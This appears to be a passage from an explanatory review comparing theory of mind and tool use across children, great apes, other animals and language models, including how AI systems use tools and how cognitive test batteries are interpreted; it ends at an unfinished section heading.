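The age at which children first understand false beliefs seemed to depend on the type of test. Explicit tests require a deliberate answer, while implicit tests measure spontaneous behaviour, often where a child looks and for how long. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone searched in a place that did not fit her false belief, as if this surprised them. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a mistaken person would be expected to search.

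Several attempts to reproduce such findings failed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign that 18-month-olds had a clear expectation about what a mistaken person would do. They suggested that infants may track whether someone knows something without always representing what the person believes. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), co-authored by Southgate, concluded that the original method could not assess false-belief understanding in two-year-olds. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* used increasingly realistic scenes and still could not reproduce the earlier results.

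Defenders of the original findings reply that some replications changed important details, and that children must be absorbed in the action before they predict what comes next. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* responds to these arguments in detail and calls for collaborative studies.

The largest such study, ManyBabies 2, began with the simpler difference between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched an animation in which one character flees from another through a forked tunnel and hides in a box at one exit, then moves to a box at the other exit. The chaser sees where the other character ends up in one version, but is behind a door and doesn't see in the other. The chaser then enters the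 tunnel, and the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at.

Adults looked more at the exit near the hidden character when the chaser knew where to go than when it didn't. Toddlers favoured that exit in both cases, but Zimmer reports that they favoured it more when the chaser was ignorant, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Inattention doesn't easily explain this, because when toddlers in a pilot study only had to follow the chaser's goal, they spent about 71% of their time looking at the exits on the correct one. Wang and Leslie's default could explain why toddlers expected an ignorant chaser to go to the right place, but not why they expected this more strongly than when the chaser knew where to go.

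The experiment did not test false beliefs, and Schuwerk and colleagues could not tell whether toddlers were unable to distinguish knowledge from ignorance in others or the animation was a poor way to detect that ability. Still, a method that hasn't shown toddlers making this distinction can't yet support claims about their understanding of beliefs.

These results make it harder to argue that implicit and explicit theory of mind are separate abilities. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children first respond appropriately, as toddlers, to a mistaken person they are interacting with, and later, as preschoolers, become able to judge what that person believes. Their proposal may be right, but it needs better evidence from interaction than the looking studies have provided.

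### Language and self-control

Some aphasic patients pass false-belief tests, but language seems to matter while the ability develops. In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children. Those with deaf parents, who had learned sign language from birth, did about as well as hearing children. Deaf children with hearing parents, who often learn language late, did worse even when the test required little language. Vocabulary and an understanding of sentences such as "she thought the marble was in the basket" predicted who would pass.

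Deaf children began to create Nicaraguan Sign Language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and later pupils learned a richer version. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults who had learned the early version used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief test that required little language, despite decades of social experience. Over the next two years, some of them learned to talk more about mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too. The study was small, and conversation could have taught them about minds as well as words, but it suggests that growing up among other people is not enough by itself to develop an understanding of false beliefs.

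Passing a false-belief task also seems to require executive function, or control of one's attention and actions. A child who knows the marble is in the box has to resist pointing there. In 2001, Stephanie Carlson and Louis Moses tested 107 preschoolers on tasks such as saying "night" when they saw a picture of the sun. Scores on these tasks correlated at 0.66 with theory-of-mind scores, and at 0.41 after allowing for age, verbal ability and other factors. But self-control isn't enough. Mark Sabbagh and colleagues found that Chinese preschoolers had better self-control than American ones but were no better at understanding false beliefs.

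Evidence from brain damage helps to separate inferring another person's belief from setting aside one's own knowledge. Dana Samson and colleagues described a man with right frontal damage, W.B.A., who often failed false-belief tests when he knew where the object was, but did well when he did not know and had to work out the other person's belief from clues. He could apparently infer a belief but had trouble setting aside his own knowledge. Three patients with damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet made mistakes even when they had no such knowledge to set aside. Theory of mind in the everyday sense therefore probably combines a way of representing beliefs with more general cognitive control.

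### Do apes attribute beliefs?

By 2008, researchers had good evidence that chimpanzees understand some mental states. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but not false beliefs. Apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests that required them to make a choice.

The evidence changed when researchers measured where apes looked. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which someone in a King Kong suit hides a man's stone in one of two boxes. The man leaves, and King Kong moves the stone to the other box, then takes it away. When the man returns and reaches between the boxes, an ape that attributes a false belief to him should look at the box where the stone was first hidden. Because neither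 box now contains the stone, an ape that merely expected an ignorant man to make a mistake would have no reason to favour either one.

Seventeen of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one where the man should have believed the stone was. In an earlier experiment with haystacks instead of boxes, 20 of 30 looked first at the predicted place, which could easily have been chance. Repeating that experiment with the same animals gave 19 of 31. The overall tendency was statistically significant but too weak to show what any particular ape understood.

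There are at least three ways to interpret these looks:

- **Belief attribution.** The ape represents the man as believing that the stone is in the first box.
- **Behaviour rules.** The ape expects people to search where they last saw something. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that chimpanzees could form general categories of behaviour and predict what usually follows, without any concept of a mental state.
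- **Submentalising.** In *Apes Submentalise*, Cecilia Heyes suggests that general processes of memory and attention could be enough. When the man's green shirt reappears, it might remind the ape of where the stone was when the shirt was last in view.

To test Heyes's idea, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of those looked first at the predicted one. That proportion was not significantly more than half, nor was it reliably different from the 17 of 22 in the original experiment. The better evidence against Heyes is that fewer apes looked at either box than in the original, though they may have found the shapes less interesting than the fight with King Kong.

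In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues designed a test to distinguish belief attribution from behaviour rules. Apes first encountered a cloth barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some it was opaque, while others could see through it up close. All then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind such a barrier while King Kong moves the stone and takes it away. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the stone, but the others showed no preference. The simple rule can explain this difference only if apes use their own experience to work out what the man could see. However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at the boxes, and their first looks did not differ between the groups.

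Behaviour rules can still explain the result if they include the rule that people search for something where they last had an unobstructed line of sight to it. Kano and colleagues also discuss an intermediate possibility, a minimal form of mindreading proposed by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill. An animal with this ability records where someone last encountered an object and uses that to predict their actions, but doesn't represent beliefs in general. It should fail to predict what someone will do when they are mistaken about what an object is instead of where it is. For example, someone might see a toy that is red on one side and blue on the other and think there are two toys. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on mistakes of this kind.

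Apes also adjust what they do for people. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, found that apes responded differently to someone trying to open a box depending on whether the person had a true or false belief about its contents. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, found that bonobos take account of what a partner knows when they point. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* argues in reply that this ability can't be as central to apes' interactions as it is to people's. The evidence that apes track what others have seen is strong, because it comes from several kinds of experiment. The evidence that they attribute beliefs to others in the full sense is weaker, since minimal mindreading fits the looking results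 equally well.

### Predicting beliefs and using them in language models

Many researchers began giving false-belief tests to language models in 2023, when Michal Kosinski suggested that the models might have developed theory of mind spontaneously. In the final version of his study, published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it also answered several control versions correctly, including ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did.

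Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make such models fail. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who had only read the label would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that many such errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, for example when a model failed to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. A model could make this mistake even if it could represent beliefs.

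In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising faux pas, in which someone unintentionally says something hurtful. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know the fact that made the remark hurtful, GPT-4 did well. Its earlier errors apparently came from avoiding a definite answer rather than from an inability to work one out.

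These theory-of-mind tests are less reliable for models than for people, because a model reads the whole story, including what the characters don't know, and familiar stories may have appeared in its training data. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) argues that a valid test has to distinguish a character's belief from the model's own information, and uses a task in which the model must choose an action based on the character's false belief.

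Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether the model's answers about mental states and actions are consistent. If beliefs and desires cause actions, someone who can predict an action from a belief should also be able to infer the belief from the action. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often didn't match its inferences about mental states. This is good evidence that GPT-4o lacks a coherent theory of mind, but it dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current models.

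There can also be a gap between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict mental states or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues found a related gap using stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tin of crisps, unaware that they are mouldy. GPT-4o almost always recognised what the characters didn't know, but it correctly predicted their behaviour only about half the time and did even worse at judging whether that behaviour was reasonable.

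Interaction is more demanding because the model has to find out what the other person thinks. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues had people and OpenAI's o1-preview try to persuade someone to choose a particular proposal. The model did better than people when it already knew the other person's preferences, but worse when it first had to discover them, which it could do by asking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* defines "planning theory of mind" as using a causal understanding of someone's mind to change their mental states. Models can persuade people without it, according to the paper, so persuasiveness is a poor measure of theory of mind. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) extends this kind of test from conversation to planning and action.

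People, too, can fail to act on what they know about someone else's mind. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, adults followed instructions from a speaker who couldn't see some of the objects that they could. The adults knew which objects were hidden from the speaker but often reached for one of them anyway. So a failure to use knowledge of someone's mind doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. On Moll and colleagues' account, children can respond to a mistaken person before they can say what that person believes, whereas the language models in these tests could often state the belief but not act on it.

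## Tool use

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as tool use, although it ought to be easier to identify than theory of mind because tools and their effects are visible. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013), in *A Tool for Every Job*, compared ten well-known definitions and found no criterion common to all of them. They also checked 100 publications that describe tool use and found that fewer than half clearly cite a definition.

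### What counts as a tool

In 1980, Benjamin Beck, who studied animal behaviour, published the most influential definition of tool use. By his definition, an animal uses a tool when it uses an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must orient it properly. In 2011, Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised the definition to include attached objects that the animal can manipulate.

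St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, thought that Beck's definition dealt poorly with tools that gather or convey information. For example, a wild gorilla tested the depth of water with a stick, which changed only what the gorilla knew. They defined tool use as controlling a freely manipulable object either to change something physically through a dynamic interaction, such as a blow, or to mediate the flow of information.

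| Case | Beck | Shumaker and colleagues | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee fishes for termites with a stick | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vulture drops a stone on an egg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gull drops a shell on a rock | No | No | No |
| A spider catches flies in a fixed web | No | No | No |
| A gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| A person looks up a fact with a search engine | No | No | Arguable |

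The vulture and the gull both make something hard hit something breakable, but the vulture holds the stone, while the gull holds the shell and not the rock. Crain and colleagues describe an even closer pair. An otter that pounds a shell on a stone resting on its belly is using a tool under the two newer definitions, but a fish that pounds a shell on a fixed rock is not. Their own definition covers both, because it allows any selected object outside the user's body that serves an intermediate task. It also covers a beaver's dam, which the other definitions exclude.

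A spider feels the vibrations of trapped prey through its web, so the web carries information. The web fails St. Amant and Horton's definition only because the spider can't freely manipulate it. The ogre-faced spider is harder to classify because it holds a small net and catches prey with it. Whether that counts as tool use depends on whether silk from the spider's own body is an external object.

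A search engine also mediates information, but its users don't hold it, and a program on a distant server is hardly an object. In their proposal for testing AI systems, Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by defining tool use as using external objects, systems or resources to help pursue a goal. That definition also covers the gull's use of a rock. Chimpanzees and language models both use tools in this broad sense, but that doesn't show that they share a more specific ability.

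### One ability or several?

Dani and Ramsey (2025) argue in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* that tool use is a general ability to recognise objects as means to an end and use them that way. They divide it according to whether the user keeps hold of the tool and whether the tool works mechanically or through information. Among mechanical uses, a chimpanzee keeps hold of the stick it digs with, while a vulture lets go of its stone. Among informational uses, a gorilla keeps hold of a stick to learn something, while ground squirrels throw material to stop snakes from finding their burrows.

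Critics reply that tool use is too mixed a category to predict much about the minds of the animals in it. Digger wasps hammer soil with pebbles, apparently by instinct. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* therefore distinguishes flexible tool users from stereotyped ones. In 2011, Irmgard Teschke and colleagues compared woodpecker finches that used tools with others that did not, and with a related species that never does. The tool users were no better at problems about physical objects, and they did better on only one test of general learning.

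Tool use takes more motor skill than it may seem to. Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam note that a held tool adds at least one new way to move, such as turning a screw with a screwdriver. The user must coordinate the rest of the body around the tool and control its tip instead of a hand. Partly for this reason, understanding a problem may not be enough to solve it with a tool. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes two studies in which apes had to move food through a maze without dropping it into traps. Few of the inexperienced apes who had to use a stick learned to avoid the traps, unlike the apes who could use their fingers. The stick may have divided their attention and deprived them of what their fingers would have felt.

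Some tool use requires more planning than others. Chimpanzees sometimes carry their termite tools for half a mile before using them, whereas a vulture can pick up a stone beside the egg. Causal understanding helps a user predict what an action will do (the second of Pearl's levels), but a wasp may manage without it. Tool use, like reading comprehension, is therefore a product of several abilities, but the abilities it requires can vary. Reading comprehension always needs both decoding and language, while in tool use instinct can sometimes replace understanding, and copying can replace invention.

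### A crow's hook and a cow's brush

In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported an apparent case of invention by a New Caledonian crow. They put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows, Betty and Abel, a choice of straight or hooked wire to lift it out. When Abel took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook. The researchers then offered only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty made a hook and got the food nine times, and Abel got it once with the wire still straight.

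Many people concluded that Betty had worked out the solution in her head, because she seemed to have no experience of bending wire. But in 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species bend the plant stems they use as tools. They often wedge one end and pull the other sideways with the beak, much as Betty did. She may have applied a familiar technique to a new material. That weakens the case for insight, though she may still have understood what a hook does. Rooks don't use tools in the wild, but in a 2009 experiment by Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery, captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, after first using ready-made ones.

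In 2011, Sarah Beck and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds rarely thought of making a hook from a bendable material, while eight-year-olds did as well as adults. Even the youngest could easily make one after watching someone else do it. Children can therefore learn from others to make a tool before they can invent it themselves, so the two abilities are separate by the developmental test, at least in that direction.

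Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, apparently taught herself to scratch herself with sticks. In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg published an experiment in which they repeatedly laid a deck brush in front of her, with the bristles pointing left or right at random. DW's *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026) reports that she did 70 trials and used the bristled end about 2.5 times as often as the handle. Because the placement was random, a cow that used whichever end was nearest would have used the two about equally.

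Which end she used also depended on where she scratched. Veronika rubbed her back with the bristles in broad sweeps but used the handle carefully on her udder and belly, according to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, a statement from the researchers' university. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* adds that she adjusted her grip in anticipation of the result. Previously, chimpanzees were the only nonhuman animals known to consistently use different parts of one tool for different purposes.

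Veronika's flexibility doesn't require insight. She could have learned by trial and error which end of the tool suited which area of skin, since each scratch gives immediate feedback and her owner told DW that she had practised for years. The experiment also involved only one animal. Christian Nawroth, an expert on farm animals, told Science Media Centre Spain in *It is demonstrated for the first time* (2026) that the experiment can show that a cow is capable of flexible tool use, but not how common the ability is.

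### Patients who misuse tools

Brain damage provides better evidence of what tool use requires. Apraxia is difficulty with skilled action that weakness alone does not explain. It usually follows damage to the left side of the brain, but it affects both hands. Some patients misuse everyday tools, while others have trouble imitating gestures or miming actions. According to *Contribution of the posterior parietal cortex in reaching, grasping, and using objects*, patients may have only one of these problems, so apraxia is not a single disorder.

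There are two main accounts of why people with apraxia have trouble using tools. On the manipulation-based account, the brain stores the movements that go with familiar tools, such as the grip and swing for a hammer, and apraxia damages this store. *Tool Use and Affordance* (Osiurak and Badets, 2016) contrasts this with a reasoning-based account, which emphasises knowledge of mechanics. On this second account, a person understands, for instance, that a hard, heavy object will drive in a nail, and works out the movements from there. Supporters call this process technical reasoning. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* gives the example of someone realising that a flathead screwdriver can also prise things open.

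A person can know what a tool is for and still use it poorly. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes AA, a patient who performed tool actions poorly. He matched objects by function about as well as healthy people (0.87 against 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1), but he scored 0.47 on questions about the precise use of tools, while healthy people averaged 0.93. He may have lost stored knowledge of movements, but losing the ability to reason about mechanics might produce similar scores.

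Tests with unfamiliar tools help separate the two accounts. In a typical test, the patient chooses a new tool and uses it to get an object out of a box. A 2016 commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory* explains that stored movements can't help, because the patient has never learned any for that tool. Patients with left brain damage who misuse familiar tools tend to do badly on these tests too, which is the main evidence for technical reasoning.

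Some people with semantic dementia have nearly the reverse of AA's problem. They forget what familiar tools are for but can still solve mechanical problems with new ones. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* notes that nobody seems to have found this pattern after left brain damage. Patients with such damage often do better with familiar tools than with new ones, probably because knowing what a tool is for partly makes up for poor mechanical reasoning. Using familiar tools therefore seems to draw on at least two kinds of knowledge.

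The link between using familiar tools and using new ones does not prove that both depend on the same mechanism, because strokes often damage large areas of the brain. *The neural basis of human tool use* makes this point about the link between misusing tools and failing to imitate gestures, which may depend on separate but neighbouring mechanisms. Buxbaum (2017) reviews evidence that people use stored knowledge of movements, and proposes a model with two routes to tool use. In *Missing in action*, Lockman, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2020) object that an account centred on reasoning neglects action itself.

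Tool use seems most likely to combine reasoning with stored movements. Nobody can choose a completely new tool by remembering how to hold it. But the amnesic patient H.M. improved at tracing with a pencil over several days, so people can store practised movements with a tool. Reasoning may matter most when a person chooses or adapts a tool, and stored skill when they repeat a familiar action quickly and precisely.

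### Does tool use share a mechanism with grammar?

Using pliers adds a step within an action, because the hand closes the jaws and the jaws grip the object. Sentences can also have parts inside other parts. In 2021, Simon Thibault and colleagues tested whether the brain handles the two kinds of structure similarly. They scanned people who prepared to move pegs with pliers or a bare hand, and who also read sentences of varying grammatical complexity.

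Tool use and complicated grammar produced similar patterns of activity in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Bare-handed actions and a test of verbal working memory did not activate this shared area. After practising with pliers for half an hour, people were better at understanding difficult sentences, such as "The scientist whom the poet admires writes an article". People who practised with a bare hand did not show this improvement. Practice with complicated sentences also improved people's use of the pliers.

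The scans alone are weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Each point in a scan covers a very large number of neurons, so two separate groups of cells could look like one. Activity during a task also doesn't show that the task depends on it. The transfer result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed one ability and measured the other. But the result is surprising, since practice on working memory tasks barely improves reasoning, so other laboratories need to repeat it. The transfer may also reflect a brief boost to a shared process instead of a lasting improvement in either ability.

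Even if tool use and language share a process, that would not make them a single ability. In 1993, Costanza Papagno and colleagues reported that among 699 patients with left brain damage, 149 had aphasia but no apraxia and ten had apraxia but no aphasia. The researchers measured apraxia by having patients imitate movements, so the result applies only indirectly to tools. It suggests that brain damage can impair language and skilled action separately, though it often impairs both.

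### How AI systems use tools

A language model produces text and relies on other software to act on it, such as by pressing keys or running programs. For example, if someone asks how many dollars they would get today for 340 Swiss francs, the model can write a request for the current exchange rate, which other software then looks up.

1. The developers have put descriptions of the available programs in the model's context window, including what information each program needs.
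2. The model chooses a currency converter instead of answering from memory, since exchange rates change.
3. It writes a request in a fixed format with the program's name, the amount and the two currencies.
4. The surrounding software, often called a harness, runs the program and adds the result to the context window.
5. The model reads the result and either answers or makes another request.

A model can make mistakes in choosing a tool, calling it or interpreting its result. When converting a price to another currency, for example, it might rely on an old exchange rate from its training data instead of looking up the current one, swap the two currencies, or treat an error message as a price. Burnell and colleagues separate the ability to produce an output from the ability to decide which output to produce, and they count tool use as part of the first. Under this division, a model that wrote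 perfect requests to the wrong programs would be good at tool use but would need better planning or reasoning.

Toolformer, a system that Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta described in 2023, learned when a calculator or a search was useful without needing a person to label each case. The researchers had a language model insert possible tool requests into ordinary text, then ran them. They kept only the requests whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on those examples.

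Longer tasks require the model to combine many requests with a conversation. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent and must look up and change records while following a company's rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86% of the retail tasks in a revised version of the benchmark, and developers have released stronger models since.

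Repeated attempts matter because an ability is something a system can do reliably. An average score can make a model look much more dependable than it is. For example, a model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding eight times in a row.

### Does the tool's ability belong to the system?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external object can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

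Clark and Chalmers did not think that every useful object is part of its user's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the address down because he had accepted it as true. They thought the internet would usually fail these conditions. By the same standard, a language model's own saved notes are a better candidate for being part of its mind than a web page, which the model may never have seen and shouldn't automatically trust.

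Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. A notebook also works very differently from human memory, since its entries don't fade or change when Otto acquires new beliefs. This is a fairly strong objection to treating Otto's notebook as memory in the psychological sense. It matters less for a list of abilities, because an ability is what someone can reliably do, however they do it, and Otto can find the museum only when he has his notebook.

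Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. They point out that developers often don't disclose how a system works and that its parts may be hard to separate. But the resulting score depends on the harness as well as the model, and tools can change what the test measures. For example, a history test no longer measures a system's semantic memory if the system can search the internet.

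One remedy is to test the system with and without its tools. On one set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer answered 40.4% correctly with its tools and 14.8% without them. The gain of 25.6 percentage points required both the model and the calculator, because a calculator can't read the problems and would score zero alone. There is therefore no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

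Burnell and colleagues also recommend giving the people in the comparison group the same tools as the AI system. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures something different from what it measured without tools. If the people and the system can both search the internet, the history test compares how well they search.

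## Comparing the abilities of apes, children and other animals

Comparative psychologists often give several species the same tests and report a cognitive profile for each, which is a separate score for each ability on a list. Profiles can show whether one species does better at everything or only at some things, provided the tests measure the same abilities in every species. Fair comparisons between people and AI systems have the same requirement.

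### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose this age because the children could walk and talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks cover space, quantities and causes. The social tasks cover learning from others, communication and theory of mind, which here means following someone's gaze and working out what they are trying to do. The battery does not test whether participants understand false beliefs.

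| Average success | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding food by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

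If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead in both the social and physical domains. Herrmann and colleagues instead favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special social abilities for learning from the people around them, and that children use these to acquire their other abilities, including mathematics and the use of complicated tools. The hypothesis predicts that at some early age children will be ahead of apes socially but level with them physically, as they were in this study.

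The overall scores exaggerate the contrast between the domains, because a few trials have a large effect on them. The social score is the average of three scales, one of which consists only of the copying task, which had three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie in the physical domain depends partly on the stick task, which had a single trial. Without it, the children lead by about 5 points. A larger lead in the social domain still fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but it does not rule out a small general advantage.

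Herrmann and colleagues also consider a different explanation, that the ability to reason about unseen causes, such as other people's intentions, may distinguish humans. The children did better than both ape species on the three causal tasks that required a judgment before acting, such as inferring from a rattle that a cup contained food.

In a follow-up, Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave young children, chimpanzees and bonobos 14 tasks, plus three to check attention and motivation. At age two, the children did as well as the apes on physical tasks and better on social ones. By four, they did better on both. This fits the idea that early social abilities help children acquire physical ones, though a general ability that matures slowly could produce the same pattern.

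### Testers, rearing and materials

In the 2007 study, a human tested every participant, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no significant difference when apes interacted with their own species rather than with humans. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to their social scores. This reasonably addresses the concern that the apes were nervous, but relaxed apes could still have found human gestures unfamiliar.

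Differences in rearing are therefore a stronger objection. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) note in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the children had seen people point at things every day of their lives, while most of the apes in such studies had not. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) report in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that the chimpanzees in the 2007 study were orphans whom people had raised alongside other young chimpanzees, so they had plenty of contact with humans but did not grow up in a family. In an earlier experiment on finding hidden objects from a pointing gesture, children did better than a group of apes. Leavens compared the children with the only two apes in the group that had grown up in a human cultural environment, and those two did about as well as the children. This suggests that upbringing could explain some of the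 species difference, though two animals are too few to settle the matter.

Leavens and colleagues also object that the apes were in cages and much older than the children. The chimpanzees in the 2007 study were 3 to 21 years old. The objection about cages is weaker for this study, because the children, like some of the apes, sat behind a window with finger holes. Other apes sat behind a mesh panel.

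A comparison of pointing shows how much such details can matter. Researchers put a toy less than 2 metres from one-year-old children, who could see it but not reach it. About half the children stayed where they were and pointed. All ten apes tested with food went as close to it as they could before gesturing. The researchers concluded that only humans understand that they can communicate about an object from a distance. But the apes' food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and colleagues put food in front of 166 chimpanzees, at about the distance they estimated the toy had been from the children, roughly half signalled without moving closer.

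The apes in the original comparison may have been able to signal from where they stood but preferred to be near the food, just as a person who could point at a cake from the door will often walk up to the counter first. The second study shows that the original result is poor evidence that chimpanzees can't understand signals as children do. It doesn't prove that they can, since it matched little besides the distance.

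Researchers also have to adapt the materials to animals with different bodies. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version of the battery for 37 parrots of four species, with as few changes as possible. The parrots often did no better than chance, although members of the same species had done well in earlier experiments. They still scored about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks. If animals that are mostly guessing can match chimpanzees, the social tasks probably don't distinguish well between weaker performers. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did much better on a similar set of tests.

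The human sample can be unrepresentative too. Boesch (2007), in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, objects that psychologists tend to compare captive chimpanzees with middle-class Western people and draw conclusions about both species. Children's development varies between populations. Tzeltal speakers in Mexico describe one object as uphill or downhill of another instead of to its left or right, and their children learn this system first. In some populations, children pass false-belief tests much later than age four. The German children's scores are evidence of what some human two-year-olds can do, but other groups may have a different profile.

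### Which scores go together

Using a single social score assumes that scores on the social tasks rise and fall together. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and others examined which scores did so among the chimpanzees and among the children, using every task except the one with the stick. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) summarises the results. The children's scores formed three groups: spatial tasks, some other physical tasks, and six social tasks. The chimpanzees' scores formed only two: spatial tasks, and a mix of physical and social tasks.

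Because of this difference, a child with a high social score will tend to do well on most of the social tasks, while two chimpanzees might get the same score because one is good at following gaze and the other is good at pointing. Neither skill would help us predict how that chimpanzee did on the other tasks. The children did better than the chimpanzees on five of the six social tasks, but we can't conclude that chimpanzees have less of a single social ability, because they may not have one.

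The evidence for a different structure is not strong, partly because some tasks were too hard for the chimpanzees. They averaged only 10% on the copying task, which leaves little variation to correlate. The analysis also failed to find a general factor in the children, even though researchers reliably find one in older people, so its failure to find one in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack it.

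William Hopkins and colleagues did report a general factor in 2014, after giving 99 chimpanzees 13 of the tasks. Relatedness between the animals accounted for about half of the variation in this factor, and the results were much the same when 86 of the chimpanzees retook the tests two years later. The disagreement comes partly from a choice of method. Factor analysts often "rotate" their factors, redistributing the shared variation so that each factor depends mainly on a few tasks. Rotation makes groups of tasks easier to see but can hide a general factor. In the Hopkins data, the general factor was visible before rotation and seemed to disappear afterwards, although the correlations between the tasks had not changed.

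*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether apes' scores are consistent enough to analyse in this way. The researchers gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable differences between individuals predicted the scores better than passing circumstances did. Nonsocial tasks correlated substantially, but social tasks did not correlate with each other or with the nonsocial ones. These results agree with the 2010 study's finding that apes have no distinct social factor, but not with its finding that their social and physical scores correlate.

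Unreliable tests could explain some of the missing correlations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, one of the six tasks gave such inconsistent results that the researchers judged it unsuitable for comparing individuals. Manuel Bohn, who led the study, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that researchers have no tests designed specifically to measure the different parts of ape cognition.

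### Is there a *g* in animals?

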